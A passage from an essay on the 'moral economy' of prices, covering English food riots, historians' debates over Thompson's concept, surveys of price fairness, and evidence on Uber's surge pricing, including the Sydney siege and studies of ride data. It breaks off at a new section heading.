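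He thought the evidence against price controls was much thinner. Wendy Thwaites, who studied the Assize of Bread in Oxford, found that it may have made bread slightly more expensive in normal years but limited price rises in years of dearth. A poor family might well have accepted that trade-off, as people accept the cost of insurance. Stopping grain barges and regulating bread prices could therefore have opposite effects on who ate, although people defended both as ways of protecting the local poor.

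### Riot as a bargaining tactic

John Bohstedt raises the hardest problem for anyone who wants to use Thompson's idea today. In a 1983 book on riots in England and Wales, he described the small market towns of Devon, where rioters and magistrates kept to what he called a "protocol". The crowd avoided serious violence and did not attack property in general. Magistrates sometimes let the crowd fix prices, because they cared more about peace than about a dealer's profits. Bohstedt was sure rioting worked, since otherwise it would have been "neither so frequent nor so orderly".

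In *The Politics of Provisions* (2010), Bohstedt extended the argument to three centuries. He thinks rioters acted more from necessity than from attachment to Tudor market rules. Crowds repeatedly declared that they would rather hang than starve, and rioting let them press for food without the humiliation of asking for charity or poor relief.

The authorities could also reward the poor for not rioting. In 1766 the gentry around Melksham, in Wiltshire, raised a subscription "in consideration of the poor not having joined in the late riots". They gave beef to more than 1,600 people, but only in November, months after the worst of the crisis. The historian Adrian Randall suspects that the poor in nearby towns that had rioted may have done better.

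Thompson died before the later book appeared, but he admired the earlier one and agreed that riots worked. He thought that over two centuries the threat of riot had pushed governments, parishes and charities to act, and may have prevented starvation. The two historians disagree about what the rioters contributed to the bargain.

Suppose a crowd holds out for wheat at five shillings when the farmers want eight. The crowd may believe that a farmer has no right to ask for more than five, or it may have worked out that five is the lowest price a magistrate will tolerate. It would behave in much the same way on market day in either case. Even agreement on a single price is little evidence that the crowd thinks that price is fair, because a few hundred people bargaining together need a price everyone can name, and last year's price will do simply because everyone remembers it.

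Conduct that gained the crowd nothing, such as returning the farmers' sacks at Honiton, is better evidence of a belief about duty. So are statements that were dangerous for rioters to make. In December 1766 Walter Stephens faced a charge of riot before a special court in Gloucestershire that could impose the death penalty. According to the Crown's brief, he had declared that what the mob had done was "right and justifiable". The brief may be inaccurate, but a man who regarded the riot only as a tactic would have had little reason to defend it in those terms.

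The tactical and moral explanations can both be true. Bohstedt (2014), in *Food Riots and the Politics of Provisions in World History*, compared cases from early modern England to the food riots of 2008 in Egypt, West Africa and Haiti. He listed "shared ideologies" alongside "strategic bargaining" among the things that usually shape such conflicts. He also observed that if hunger and outrage were enough to cause food riots, world history would consist mostly of them. People must also be able to act together and expect the gains to outweigh the punishment.

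A riot is therefore evidence that people had a grievance, could organise and thought they might succeed. Where nobody rioted, any one of these may have been missing. The records of who rioted also have gaps, which make some groups look quieter than they were.

### Farm workers and women in the records

Historians long agreed that farm labourers seldom rioted over food. Thompson noted their "relative inactivity", and Bohstedt thought that dependence on their employers and on poor relief kept them from rioting. Andrew Charlesworth and Adrian Randall added that farmers sold food to their workers at reasonable prices or ignored their pilfering. Griffin challenges this view in *Rural Workers and the Role of the Rural in Eighteenth-Century English Food Rioting*, using newspaper reports and court records, mostly from southern and western England and the North Riding of Yorkshire.

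At Holnest, in Dorset, labouring people stopped a baker's cart and got him to sell them bread. They paid the full price and left peacefully. At Cerne Abbas, also in Dorset, a gardener asked extortionate prices for potatoes and carrots until a group of women insisted on paying a shilling a peck and twopence a bundle respectively. In the Yorkshire parish of Aysgarth, crowds stopped several carts within a few days. The authorities arrested mostly farm labourers, along with woolcombers, an innkeeper and a dancing master.

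Some country people made other demands alongside lower food prices. At Edenbridge, in Kent, a group of twenty or more wanted cheaper wheat and flour and also higher wages. A court convicted six labourers, who had twenty-three children between them, and fined them a shilling each.

Griffin argues that riots like these went unrecorded more often than those in market towns, because they were small and newspapers covered large areas of the countryside poorly. Bohstedt's sample left out crowds below a minimum size. Griffin's cases show that some farm labourers shared the practices of the towns, but they cannot establish how common rural riots were.

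The records of women's part in riots have a similar weakness. Bohstedt counted 240 food riots in England and Wales between 1790 and 1810, and could tell the sex of the rioters in 158 of them. Women took part in 77 of those, or 49 per cent. Thompson doubted that the reports could support such a count. A letter of 1740 from Norwich describes "the common People", "the Multitude" and some "disorderly Fellows", and first mentions women when soldiers fire into the crowd and shoot two of them. Thompson also cited Alan Booth's study of north-west England, which found 46 food disturbances between 1790 and 1801, only 12 of which were in Bohstedt's sample.

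### Starvation without riot

In 1847 the Queen's speech to Parliament congratulated the Irish on suffering famine with "patience and resignation". Yet crowds in Ireland had once behaved much like those in England. In 1758 the preacher John Wesley found a crowd at Sligo unloading a Dutch ship that dealers had filled with corn. The people took the corn to market and sold it at the common price on the owners' behalf, without hurting anyone.

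Thompson suggests that food riots became less common in Ireland because they achieved little. Fewer of the governing gentry lived close enough to feel threatened, and Ireland had no poor law through which a frightened parish could provide relief. If he is right, people could have rioted less without changing their minds about hoarding or exports.

During the Bengal famine of 1943–44, people starved in the streets of Calcutta. A British medical officer testified that they had died in front of shops "bulging with grain", and blamed a fatalistic attitude for the absence of riots. The historian Paul Greenough gave a fuller explanation. In his account, Bengali peasants believed that prosperity came from those above them, such as the goddess Laksmi, kings, patrons or parents. People in trouble looked for a new patron and appealed for help, speaking of gifts and boons and seldom of rights. Greenough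 took their conduct in the famine as a sign that they still accepted these values.

Thompson found the argument interesting but the evidence slender. He thought Greenough had made Bengali beliefs too uniform and had not considered other reasons why families broke up. Greenough had also exaggerated the contrast with Europe by relying on a lurid letter describing European rioters massacring one another. Thompson pointed out that English food rioters rarely used the language of rights either. They called dealers rogues and sometimes appealed to justice, but "duties", "reciprocity" and even "rights" are mostly historians' words for what they meant.

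Even on Greenough's reading, the lack of unrest in Calcutta does not show that the starving thought shopkeepers were entitled to keep the rice. By his account, they wailed, begged and held out dying children to make somebody take responsibility for feeding them. They may have expected a great deal of the rich and had no way to enforce it. People may stay peaceful without consenting, because they are weak, afraid, alone or still hoping for help.

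### Where Thompson drew the line

By 1991 scholars were applying the term "moral economy" so widely that Thompson tried to set limits on its use. He had generally used it only for confrontations in the market over access to "necessities", by which he meant essential food. It covered the beliefs and customs surrounding the sale of food in a dearth, the claims crowds made on the authorities, and the outrage people felt when others profited from an emergency that threatened lives. He wrote that anyone who used the term elsewhere would have to redefine it, or "there will be some loss of focus".

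Thompson was particularly wary of treating any set of moral attitudes as a moral economy. Keith Snell had extended the term to the poor laws, yearly hirings, fair wages and even popular fashion and leisure. Thompson objected that if values were enough, we would be "turning up moral economies everywhere", and he asked whether pirates, who had strong customs, had one too. His own concept also required a view of each person's economic role, customary practices that supported that view, and a particular balance of power between classes. By this standard, a survey in which most people call surge pricing unfair is evidence of a value but is not enough to establish a moral economy.

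The sociologist Charles Tilly offered a narrower test, which Thompson printed in a footnote. Tilly thought the term "moral economy" made sense when people could claim a commodity by a right that didn't depend on money, such as a community member's claim that overrode price, and when third parties would act to support the claim. He warned that without these features the term might mean only tradition, or exchange outside the established market, and would lose its force.

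Preston's market comes close to passing this test, since its rules let townspeople buy before outsiders. The townspeople still had to pay, as did most of Thompson's rioters, so Tilly's test fits the food riots only if a right to buy at the customary price counts as a right other than money. Counting it seems reasonable, because it protects a poor buyer from being outbid by a richer one. A shopper who resents a price but has no claim to a lower one would fail the test.

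### Weavers, peasants and credit scores

Thompson was "more than half persuaded" by one extension of the idea, Adrian Randall's study of the Gloucestershire weavers, who took industrial action in 1756 and rioted over food ten years later. In both disputes they appealed to custom and old statutes, punished people who broke the community's rules, and pressed the gentry to arbitrate. Although wages are not food and a trade dispute does not need a bad harvest, Thompson accepted that the term might help to explain the weavers' actions because they had known customs, duties they could name and a community able to act.

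The political scientist James C. Scott applied the idea to Lower Burma and Vietnam in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976). He was concerned mainly with access to land. He argued that peasants who remember famine value customs that protect them from disaster, including landlords' obligations and village charity, and may resist a new crop or method that adds to the risk. Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that peasants were shrewd, self-interested people who adjusted to the market as it suited them.

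This resembles the dispute over Bohstedt. A peasant who gives to a neighbour in a bad year may feel obliged to, or may want to secure help for a bad year of his own. Michael Watts, who studied food and famine among the Hausa of northern Nigeria, thought such customs were "not especially moral", because rulers and ruled both needed them to survive. But people can believe in a custom that also serves their interests, so proof that it was useful does not settle whether they thought it right.

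More recent studies apply the idea further from the grain market. Kirk (2025), in *EP Thompson's moral economy and legacy*, describes research on welfare states, European employment policy and the closure of Scottish industries. Kirk, a labour historian who trained at the research centre Thompson founded at Warwick, welcomes the variety, but he thinks a study has to deal with values, social relations and collective action together to meet Thompson's definition.

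Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, apply the term to machine-learning systems that sort people into categories. They observe that people can knowingly conform to a category, or fight it, only if they know it exists. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly judged borrowers by traits such as sex, race or marital status. They also refused loans in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, which anyone could see by looking at a map.

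After the law forbade this kind of discrimination, lenders turned to scores for individual borrowers. Farrell and Fourcade argue that the scores made it harder to contest a decision or to organise against it, even where racial disparities continued. Some newer systems use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Two neighbours rejected by such a system may not know that they have anything in common.

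This example has no customary price or marketplace, so it stretches Thompson's term a long way. But it shows an obstacle that his crowds also met when farmers began to sell by sample. People who cannot see how others are treated have trouble recognising a shared grievance, even if they would object strongly once they knew.

### Six conditions for testing a modern case

The six conditions of the model below are a reconstruction from Thompson's two essays, Tilly's test and the argument about visibility. None of these writers proposed them as a list.

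1. The good is a necessity. Thompson's crowds were defending access to food that they could not do without.
2. Supply is short. Dearth made the question of who should eat urgent, even when the crowd believed that hoarders had caused it.
3. People know a customary price or practice. They can say what wheat used to cost, or that the poor should buy before the dealers.
4. Each party has acknowledged duties. A farmer who keeps his corn at home, or a magistrate who ignores him, has failed in something that others expect of him.
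5. Authorities or other third parties back the claim. In the food riots these were often magistrates or neighbours, and their support could be partial or reluctant.
6. Buyers can see a common price and act together. Without this they may not discover that they have the same complaint, and can do little about it if they do.

Few real cases meet all six conditions. Sale by sample had hidden many prices well before the food riots ended, and Cornish miners were still setting prices decades after the Home Secretary told magistrates to stop helping. Thompson was half persuaded by the example of the weavers, who were fighting over wages, so a missing condition need not rule a case out.

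The effect depends on which condition is missing, though. Necessity and shortage affect how much is at stake. Without a known custom or acknowledged duty, people's anger may be only a dislike of paying extra. People who lack outside support or cannot see one another's prices may believe as firmly as the lace-workers did that a seller has wronged them, but do nothing that a historian could find.

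## What surveys say about fair and unfair prices

Surveys can find beliefs that people have never acted on. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) described the best-known survey of beliefs about prices. Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and read them short stories about shops, landlords and employers. Respondents rated the conduct in each story as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers wrote several stories in two versions to learn which details mattered, and never gave both versions to the same person.

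In the most famous story, a hardware shop has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82 per cent thought the increase unfair or very unfair. Surge-pricing systems make this kind of increase automatically.

Another story describes an early form of personalised pricing. A landlord is about to renew the lease on a small house when he learns that the tenant has taken a job very close by and so is unlikely to move. He raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 respondents, 91 per cent thought this unfair. The nine-point gap between the landlord and the shovel seller is only a little more than chance could easily produce with samples of this size. But the landlord's case involves no storm or shortage, only the use of information about one person against them.

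The same three researchers studied allocation in a companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986). They asked 191 Vancouver residents to rank the fairness of three ways a football team could distribute a few game-day tickets to an unexpectedly popular game. Of these residents, 68 per cent ranked a queue as the fairest, 28 per cent a lottery and 4 per cent an auction. Three-quarters ranked the auction last. An economist who wanted the tickets to go to those willing to pay most would rank the methods in the opposite order.

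Much of the dislike of auctions seems to be about who profits. In one story, a shop that has been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds a single doll and auctions it the week before Christmas. Seventy-four per cent thought this unfair. Only 21 per cent thought it unfair when the money would go to UNICEF, the United Nations children's charity, although a family that could not afford to bid would go without the doll in either case.

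### Dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explained most of their results by a principle they called dual entitlement. Under this principle, buyers are entitled to the reference price, which is usually the last price they paid or the normal market price, and sellers are entitled to their usual profit. A seller may charge more than the reference price to avoid a loss, but not to increase its profit.

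For a single product, this comes close to a formula. Let *p*₀ be the reference price and *p*₁ the new one, and let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be what the item cost the seller before and after. Most people will then judge the new price fair if

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₀ + max(0, *c*₁ − *c*₀)

The new price must be no higher than the reference price plus any rise in the seller's cost. The $5 increase in the price of the shovels breaks this rule because the seller's cost did not change. A grocer who pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and raises the price by 30 cents follows the rule, and 79 per cent of respondents found that acceptable.

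Because of the "max", the formula lets a factory keep the whole saving if its cost for a $200 table drops by $20. People were less sure about this, and only 53 per cent found it acceptable. The researchers had expected people to want a fixed mark-up on cost, so that savings would reach the buyer. They tested this in the companion paper with 975 responses from Toronto, using a $150 table that had become $20 cheaper to supply. Only about a third of respondents applied the fixed mark-up to a shop or a wholesaler with cheaper supplies, and about half thought fairness required no price cut.

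The public's idea of fairness therefore allows prices to ratchet upwards, though competition may prevent this. Suppose the factory's cost rises by $20, falls back, and rises by $20 again. The factory can fairly raise its price from $200 to $220 after the first rise, keep it there until people regard $220 as normal, and raise it to $240 after the second, although its cost is only $20 higher than at the start.

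Dual entitlement also permits price increases that hurt the poor. In one scenario, a landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, and a tenant on a fixed income will have to move. Three-quarters of respondents accepted this. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that these rules of fairness have little to do with charity or income distribution.

Thompson's rioters wanted more than dual entitlement gives buyers. If a farmer's crop comes in a quarter short and his costs do not change, he has to raise his price by a third to make his usual profit for the year. A generous reading of dual entitlement would permit that increase, whether or not a labourer could afford the bread. It would permit nothing higher, so the 81 per cent rise in wheat prices that Arthur Young calculated in 1796 would be unfair. A crowd that insisted on last year's price was asking the farmer to bear part of the loss from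 the shortage himself.

Applying the formula means deciding what counts as the cost and the reference price. In one survey question, a grocer hears that the wholesale price of peanut butter has gone up and immediately charges more for the jars already in the shop. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents thought this unfair, apparently because the grocer had bought those jars at the old price. The reference price can be harder to settle. When a car dealer began charging $200 above the list price for a model in short supply, 71 per cent thought it unfair. When the dealer instead withdrew a $200 discount from the list price, 42 per cent did. Customers paid $200 more than before in both versions, but in the second some people evidently took the list price, rather than the discounted price, as the reference.

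### Other countries, economists and a pandemic

*Economics Indoctrination or Selection?* (Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi 1993) reports on a 1987 postal survey of households in Zurich and West Berlin, with 645 usable replies. The questions covered snow shovels and bottled water sold at a viewpoint reachable only on foot. In the water question, 200 hikers want the 100 bottles in stock on a hot day, and the seller doubles the price from one franc or mark to two.

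For *Price Gouging in a Pandemic* (2021), Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley asked a group of Americans the original shovel question in May 2020. They asked others about a supermarket that raised the price of hand sanitiser after the first local case of Covid-19.

| Survey | Price rise | Respondents | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and colleagues, Canada, 1984–85 | Shovel, $15 to $20 | 107 | 82% |
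| Frey and colleagues, Zurich and West Berlin, 1987 | Shovel, 30 to 40 francs or marks | 159 | 82% |
| Frey and colleagues, Zurich and West Berlin, 1987 | Water, 1 to 2 francs or marks | 472 | 78% |
| Buccafusco and colleagues, United States, 2020 | Shovel, $15 to $20 | 65 | Under 50% |
| Buccafusco and colleagues, United States, 2020 | Hand sanitiser, $3 to $4 | 467 | 43% |

The first replication matched the Canadian result to the percentage point, but the second got a very different result. Part of the difference may be that each American judged several prices, including a jump from $15 to $50, which makes $20 look modest. *The Price of Fairness* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that people tolerated a moderate rise much more readily if they had already thought about a large one. The Canadian researchers had designed their survey to avoid such comparisons.

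The sample also differed. Buccafusco and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they concede that this may have affected the result. Attitudes may also have changed in 35 years, though the two surveys can't show whether they did. Nationality is a less likely explanation, because Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 people in the United States and Canada about sudden price rises and found no meaningful difference between the countries.

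Opinions about sharing scarce goods have been steadier. In 2020, 97 per cent of the Americans asked about a limit of one bottle of sanitiser per customer thought it fair, while fewer than a fifth thought an auction fair. The crowd at Oldham had imposed a similar limit in 1800. In Zurich and West Berlin, 76 per cent thought it fair to serve hikers in order of arrival, 42 per cent to let the local authority decide and 27 per cent to raise the price. Only 13 per cent approved of a random method, but the questionnaire's example was to serve everyone whose surname began with A to M, which respondents may not have seen as random.

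About two-fifths of economics students thought the higher shovel price unfair, compared with four-fifths of the public. Students on their first day of class answered much like those with at least two years of training, so Frey and colleagues concluded that economics attracts people who already like the price system. That conclusion is less certain because they compared different students at each stage rather than following the same ones through the course. Either way, economists who design a pricing system based on their own sense of what customers will tolerate are likely to get it wrong.

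The public's view does not seem to depend on living under capitalism. *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov, 1991) compared random samples of people in Moscow and New York, using identical telephone interviews in May 1990. Muscovites were less warm towards business, but the two groups had basically similar attitudes to fairness. *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995) reports that a repeat of the survey in Tehran in 1994 again found similar views on profiteering. All three samples came from very large cities, so they are weak evidence of attitudes in the countryside.

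Surveys from the pandemic support the idea that a seller's costs affect how fair people think a price rise is, though the effect is sometimes small. Snir, Levy and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans and Israelis in 2020 for *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* and found that they considered price rises fairer when higher costs caused them. In the survey by Elias and colleagues, mentioning higher production costs raised acceptance by only 4.7 percentage points. Demand had also surged in those scenarios, so respondents could not attribute the whole rise to costs.

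A different kind of explanation had a much larger effect. Elias and colleagues asked people to choose between letting a company raise its price and having a public authority cap it. Some respondents also read that a higher price might attract new suppliers or draw stock from other places, and that a cap would prevent this. Reading this explanation raised acceptance of the uncapped price from 20.7 to 43.5 per cent. Free traders had made much the same argument about corn.

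### Algorithms and personal data

The newest polls cover ride apps and shops that use personal data. In April 2026, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,183 American adults for Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026). Respondents were told that surge pricing might mean higher fares when a concert ends or the weather is bad. Forty-one per cent thought companies should have to keep prices consistent regardless of demand. Another 32 per cent would allow higher prices up to a fixed maximum, 6 per cent would allow them without a maximum, and 21 per cent were unsure.

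Seventy-three per cent of Americans want a limit on surge pricing, but almost as many accept some surge pricing (38 per cent) as reject it (41 per cent). A campaigner for limits and Uber could therefore both cite accurate figures in their favour. Opinion was clearer on who should receive the extra money. Fifty-nine per cent wanted most or all of it to go to the driver, and 2 per cent wanted it to go to the company. As with the doll auction, people cared a good deal about who profited.

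Respondents then said which reasons for giving customers different discounts on similar trips were acceptable. Fifty-two per cent accepted discounts based on habits, such as how often someone uses the service, and 45 per cent accepted discounts linked to other loyalty programmes. Twenty-seven per cent accepted favouring local residents over visitors, and 16 per cent accepted discounts based on the destination, such as an expensive hotel or a motel. Only 9 per cent accepted discounts based on other personal data, such as gender, household income or the type of device. Eighteen per cent said no reason was acceptable.

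A month later, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Data for Progress got a much more hostile answer. *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of voters called it unfair for companies to use personal data to set prices. But a discount based on how often somebody takes a ride also uses personal data, because it requires a record of their rides. If the two samples had held the same views, at least 32 per cent of people would both condemn the use of personal data in general and accept it in this case.

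The word "discount" probably accounts for some of this. Suppose a regular rider pays $27 and an occasional rider pays $30 for the same trip. The $3 difference is a discount for the regular rider if the normal fare is $30, but a surcharge on the occasional rider if it is $27. Answers about the car dealer in the Canadian survey suggest that people would mind the surcharge more. A pollster could test this by calling the difference a discount for half the sample and a surcharge for the other half.

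People may also be assuming that the price difference favors a particular group. Someone who accepts a discount based on how often a customer rides is probably thinking of a reward for loyalty. A system that maximizes profit might do the reverse, like the pharmacy in the FTC staff's example, which saves its discount codes for customers it might lose. The question about income has the same problem, because it does not specify whether the rich or the poor would pay less. A price based on income can favor the poor, as at Penzance in 1847, where the maximum price for barley was only for lower-paid men. We therefore cannot tell from the 9 per cent figure whether Americans would object to a lower fare for poor riders.

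Many people turn against personalised pricing when a critic tells them about it. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026) describes discussions with voters from closely contested congressional districts. They knew little about "surveillance pricing", but opposed it as soon as they heard a brief explanation. A group that campaigns against the practice paid for the research, and focus groups are too small to measure public opinion. A seller's explanation might make people more accepting, as the explanation about supply did in the survey by Elias and colleagues.

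People respond more mildly when the question is more neutral. In December 2025, Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans how concerned they were about online retailers using data such as their purchases, browsing and location to charge shoppers different prices. Twenty-nine per cent were very concerned, 33 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 28 per cent were neither concerned nor unconcerned. It also asked them about a retailer that let shoppers opt out if they gave up personalised deals. Forty-eight per cent said this would make them more likely to shop there, 10 per cent said less likely, and 42 per cent said it would make no difference. Being able to opt out seems to remove part of the objection for many people, but people can be concerned about a practice without judging that the seller has done wrong.

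### Answers and actions

Thompson had to assume that rioters spoke for the people who stayed at home. With a random survey, researchers can question those people too, and find the dissenters, such as the 18 per cent who didn't mind the higher price of shovels. Researchers can also change one fact in a story and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with a historical event like the riot at Honiton.

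A survey also avoids Bohstedt's objection that rioters may have named a "fair" price as a bargaining tactic. Respondents in Toronto could not lower the price of a shovel by calling it unfair, so they had little reason to say so unless they believed it.

Such answers are weak evidence of how people will act, because respondents risk nothing by giving them, whereas Thompson's rioters risked prison or the gallows. In the Canadian survey, 68 per cent said they would go to a chemist's five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Gizmodo reported on a 2026 poll by the UFCW, a grocery workers' union that wants to ban electronic shelf labels, in which 58 per cent said that digital price tags would make them less likely to use a shop. Some of these people will still use the nearer shop when it is more convenient.

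Experiments with real money offer some evidence that people act on their views of fairness. In one that Kahneman and colleagues ran at Cornell University, students first divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, either evenly or by keeping $18. Later, students could share $10 equally with someone who had divided the money evenly, or $12 equally with someone who had kept $18. Seventy-four per cent gave up a dollar to reward the fair person and leave the greedy one with nothing. The greedy student had done them no harm, so they were acting on somebody else's behalf, as people in a moral economy do.

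Elias and colleagues offered respondents an extra dollar if they would let the researchers donate a dollar to an organisation that campaigns against price controls. People who had said they preferred price controls were 25 per cent more likely to refuse. Both experiments suggest that some people hold their stated views sincerely enough to give up a dollar for them.

Surveys also give people information they seldom have. The interviewer tells the respondent the old price, the new price and the reason for the change, and in the landlord's case what the landlord was thinking. A tenant would normally see only a higher rent. Riots can show what people noticed for themselves and what made them angry enough to leave work. Unlike telephone interviews with one person at a time, they also show how magistrates and neighbours reacted.

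### Whether changeable answers can express a norm

People may share a norm even if a few words can change their answers this much, because many of those words alter the facts of the case. If people believe that a seller needs a good reason to charge more, their answers should change when the seller has one. Among the Americans surveyed in 2020, the share who thought it unfair to raise the price of sanitiser from $3 to $4 fell from 43 per cent to under a fifth when the shop promised to spend the profit on paid leave for workers affected by Covid-19. An apology without a reason reduced the share less.

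The car dealer case is more awkward, because the customer pays the same extra $200 in both versions. People made a similar distinction about wages. When a company cut pay by 7 per cent with no inflation, 62 per cent thought it unfair. When it raised pay by 5 per cent during 12 per cent inflation, only 22 per cent thought so, although the workers lost about as much buying power. In these cases people responded more to the figure on the price tag or payslip than to what it was worth.

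People may be harder to mislead about prices in markets they use every week. Buyers in Hampshire complained in 1795 about a smaller bushel at the old price. They bought grain regularly and knew what nine gallons ought to cost, whereas a survey respondent has a few seconds to think about an unfamiliar car.

The surveys are least reliable on how large a rise people will accept. Canadians were about equally critical of a grocery chain whether it charged 5, 10 or 15 per cent more in a town where it had no competition. Most Americans in 2020 accepted a rise of a third, and 86 per cent rejected one from $3 to $10, but what they had just read affected how large a rise they would accept. The Burton colliers could name a fair price, five shillings a bushel, whereas modern respondents tend to agree only on which reasons justify a price.

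These judgements may also change over time. Kahneman and colleagues thought that a reference price influences people because it is normal, and that a practice that seems unfair at first can become normal and stop seeming unfair. On this view, surge pricing could become acceptable just by lasting. But people don't always accept practices they are used to. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports surveys of two representative samples of about 1,200 Dutch people each. An overwhelming majority thought it unfair for online shops to charge customers different prices, and people also disliked some pricing practices that had been common for decades.

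Of the model's six conditions, necessity made surprisingly little difference. Canadians objected to a surcharge on Saturday restaurant bookings, and Americans in 2020 were as critical of higher prices for crisps as for sanitiser, though Elias and colleagues found the strongest opposition for health products. Supply was short in the stories about shovels and tickets but not in the one about the landlord, which drew the most objections. People had a customary price to appeal to because the interviewer had usually just stated it. They also recognised duties on both sides, since they let sellers protect their profits. The surveys did not establish whether sellers accept any duty to buyers.

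Support for outside enforcement was mixed. About three-fifths of Americans surveyed in 2020 wanted the authorities to do nothing about sanitiser priced at $4, while two-fifths of respondents in 2026 would have required ride companies to keep their prices consistent. The sixth condition was missing, because respondents learned the price from an interviewer or a screen and answered alone.

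## Surge pricing in use: rides and event tickets

Survey respondents judge hypothetical prices, while Uber passengers and people buying tickets for a concert or a World Cup match decide whether to pay real ones. These decisions can be counted, but they are harder to interpret.

### How a surge works

Uber's surge pricing originally multiplied the ordinary fare, which was based on the trip's time and distance, when too few drivers were free nearby. Government Technology gives the example of a Friday night in midtown Houston, when a multiplier of two would raise a $20 fare to $40. With a 25 per cent commission, the driver's share would rise from $15 to $30.

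The higher fare persuades some passengers to wait or take a train, and some drivers to come. Uber's app showed drivers a map of where fares were high, called a heatmap. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* compares drivers in ten large cities for whom a fault hid the map with drivers who could still see it. It attributes to the map between 10 and 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

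Ride companies also have a technical reason to avoid running out of available cars. When few drivers are available, the nearest may be far away, and nobody else can use that car during the long drive to the passenger, so available cars become scarcer still. Economists call this a wild goose chase. A company can prevent it by raising fares, or by refusing to send drivers beyond a short distance and letting passengers queue. Companies dislike the second option because passengers want to see at once which car is coming. The Canadians who ranked a queue as the fairest way to distribute football tickets might have preferred it to higher fares.

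### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. People hurried to leave the area, and Uber's surge pricing started automatically. The Tribune, citing the technology site Mashable, reported that Uber briefly charged a minimum of 100 Australian dollars and four times its usual rate for distance.

Several hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office defended the fares on Twitter. It said they had risen to encourage more drivers to come and pick up passengers in the area (Netimperative, 2014). One person replied that it was "shameful" to raise prices during a terrorist siege (CNN, 2014). Within an hour of its first message, according to The Conversation, Uber had apologised and offered refunds and free rides.

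Eight days later, in *An Apology*, Curran (2014) said that Uber had refunded all the higher fares and that no passenger had ultimately paid to leave the district that day. He conceded that not stopping the surge immediately had been "the wrong decision" and promised a standard global policy for emergencies. After critics attacked it for doubling fares during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Uber had promised to cap prices in emergencies, but it did not apply the cap in Sydney. The surge software measured demand, which rises when people flee a gunman just as it does when they leave a concert, so somebody has to recognise an emergency before a cap can be applied.

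Uber's defence was a version of Smith's argument for expensive corn, with the added claim that a high price would bring more cars. In the survey by Elias and colleagues, an explanation of this kind doubled support for an uncapped price. Uber's explanation did little to calm people in Sydney. They may not have believed it, or they may have thought that bringing in more drivers did not entitle Uber to charge frightened people A$100. A company can attract more drivers without charging riders more by paying the drivers extra out of its own funds.

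The surveys had left open whether sellers accept any duty to buyers. Uber's apology mentions a "community commitment", and its refunds are stronger evidence than the phrase because they cost money. But even the refunds are weak evidence that Uber believed it had a duty, because it was expanding in more than 250 cities and needed a good reputation. It had the same sort of reason to give way as a magistrate who wanted a crowd to go home.

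### What the ride data show

The best-known defence of surge pricing, *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two nights in New York. In March 2015, surge pricing worked normally as thousands of people left a sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden. On New Year's Eve a few months earlier, a fault had switched it off from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m., CBS News reported. The researchers found an average wait of 2.6 minutes after the concert. During the fault, expected waits rose to 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfulfilled. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, and Nosko was an economist at the University of Chicago.

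The comparison shows that passengers who asked for a car were much more likely to get one quickly when surge pricing was on. Part of the difference may come from the nights themselves, since New Year's Eve strains a whole city and a concert only a few streets. The count of unfulfilled requests also omits anyone who saw the surge price and closed the app without requesting a ride. More than four times the usual number of people opened the app after the concert, but PYMNTS's *Uber Says Surge Pricing Is Critical To App's Efficiency* reported that requests rose much less. On New Year's Eve, the study did count people who wanted a ride at the normal fare and couldn't get one.

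In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data from Houston to model how passengers and drivers respond to fares and waiting times, and then simulated a market without surge pricing, in which Uber chose one overall price level and kept to it. For every $100 that passengers spend, surge pricing makes them $3.57 better off than the single price would, and passengers at all income levels gain. Drivers are 98 cents worse off, and Uber loses 50 cents of current profit.

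This is good evidence that surge pricing doesn't simply take money from passengers or benefit only the rich. A single price that was lower than today's fare at busy times would have to be higher at quiet times, when passengers also travel. But the gain is an average over many trips, so passengers could still lose a lot on particular nights. The estimate also depends on the model. In a 2020 draft, Castillo put the passengers' gain at $6.97 per $100, almost twice the later figure.

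Among drivers, those who work long hours lose most, especially women. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes a similar pattern in a study of two Chinese cities. Surge pricing could raise drivers' total income, but part-timers gained the most and full-timers the least. Part-timers can choose to work only when fares are high, while someone who drives sixty hours a week also works the quiet hours. Most Americans in the NORC survey wanted drivers to get the extra money from surge pricing, but the drivers who depend most on the work seem to benefit least.

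### Pay set trip by trip

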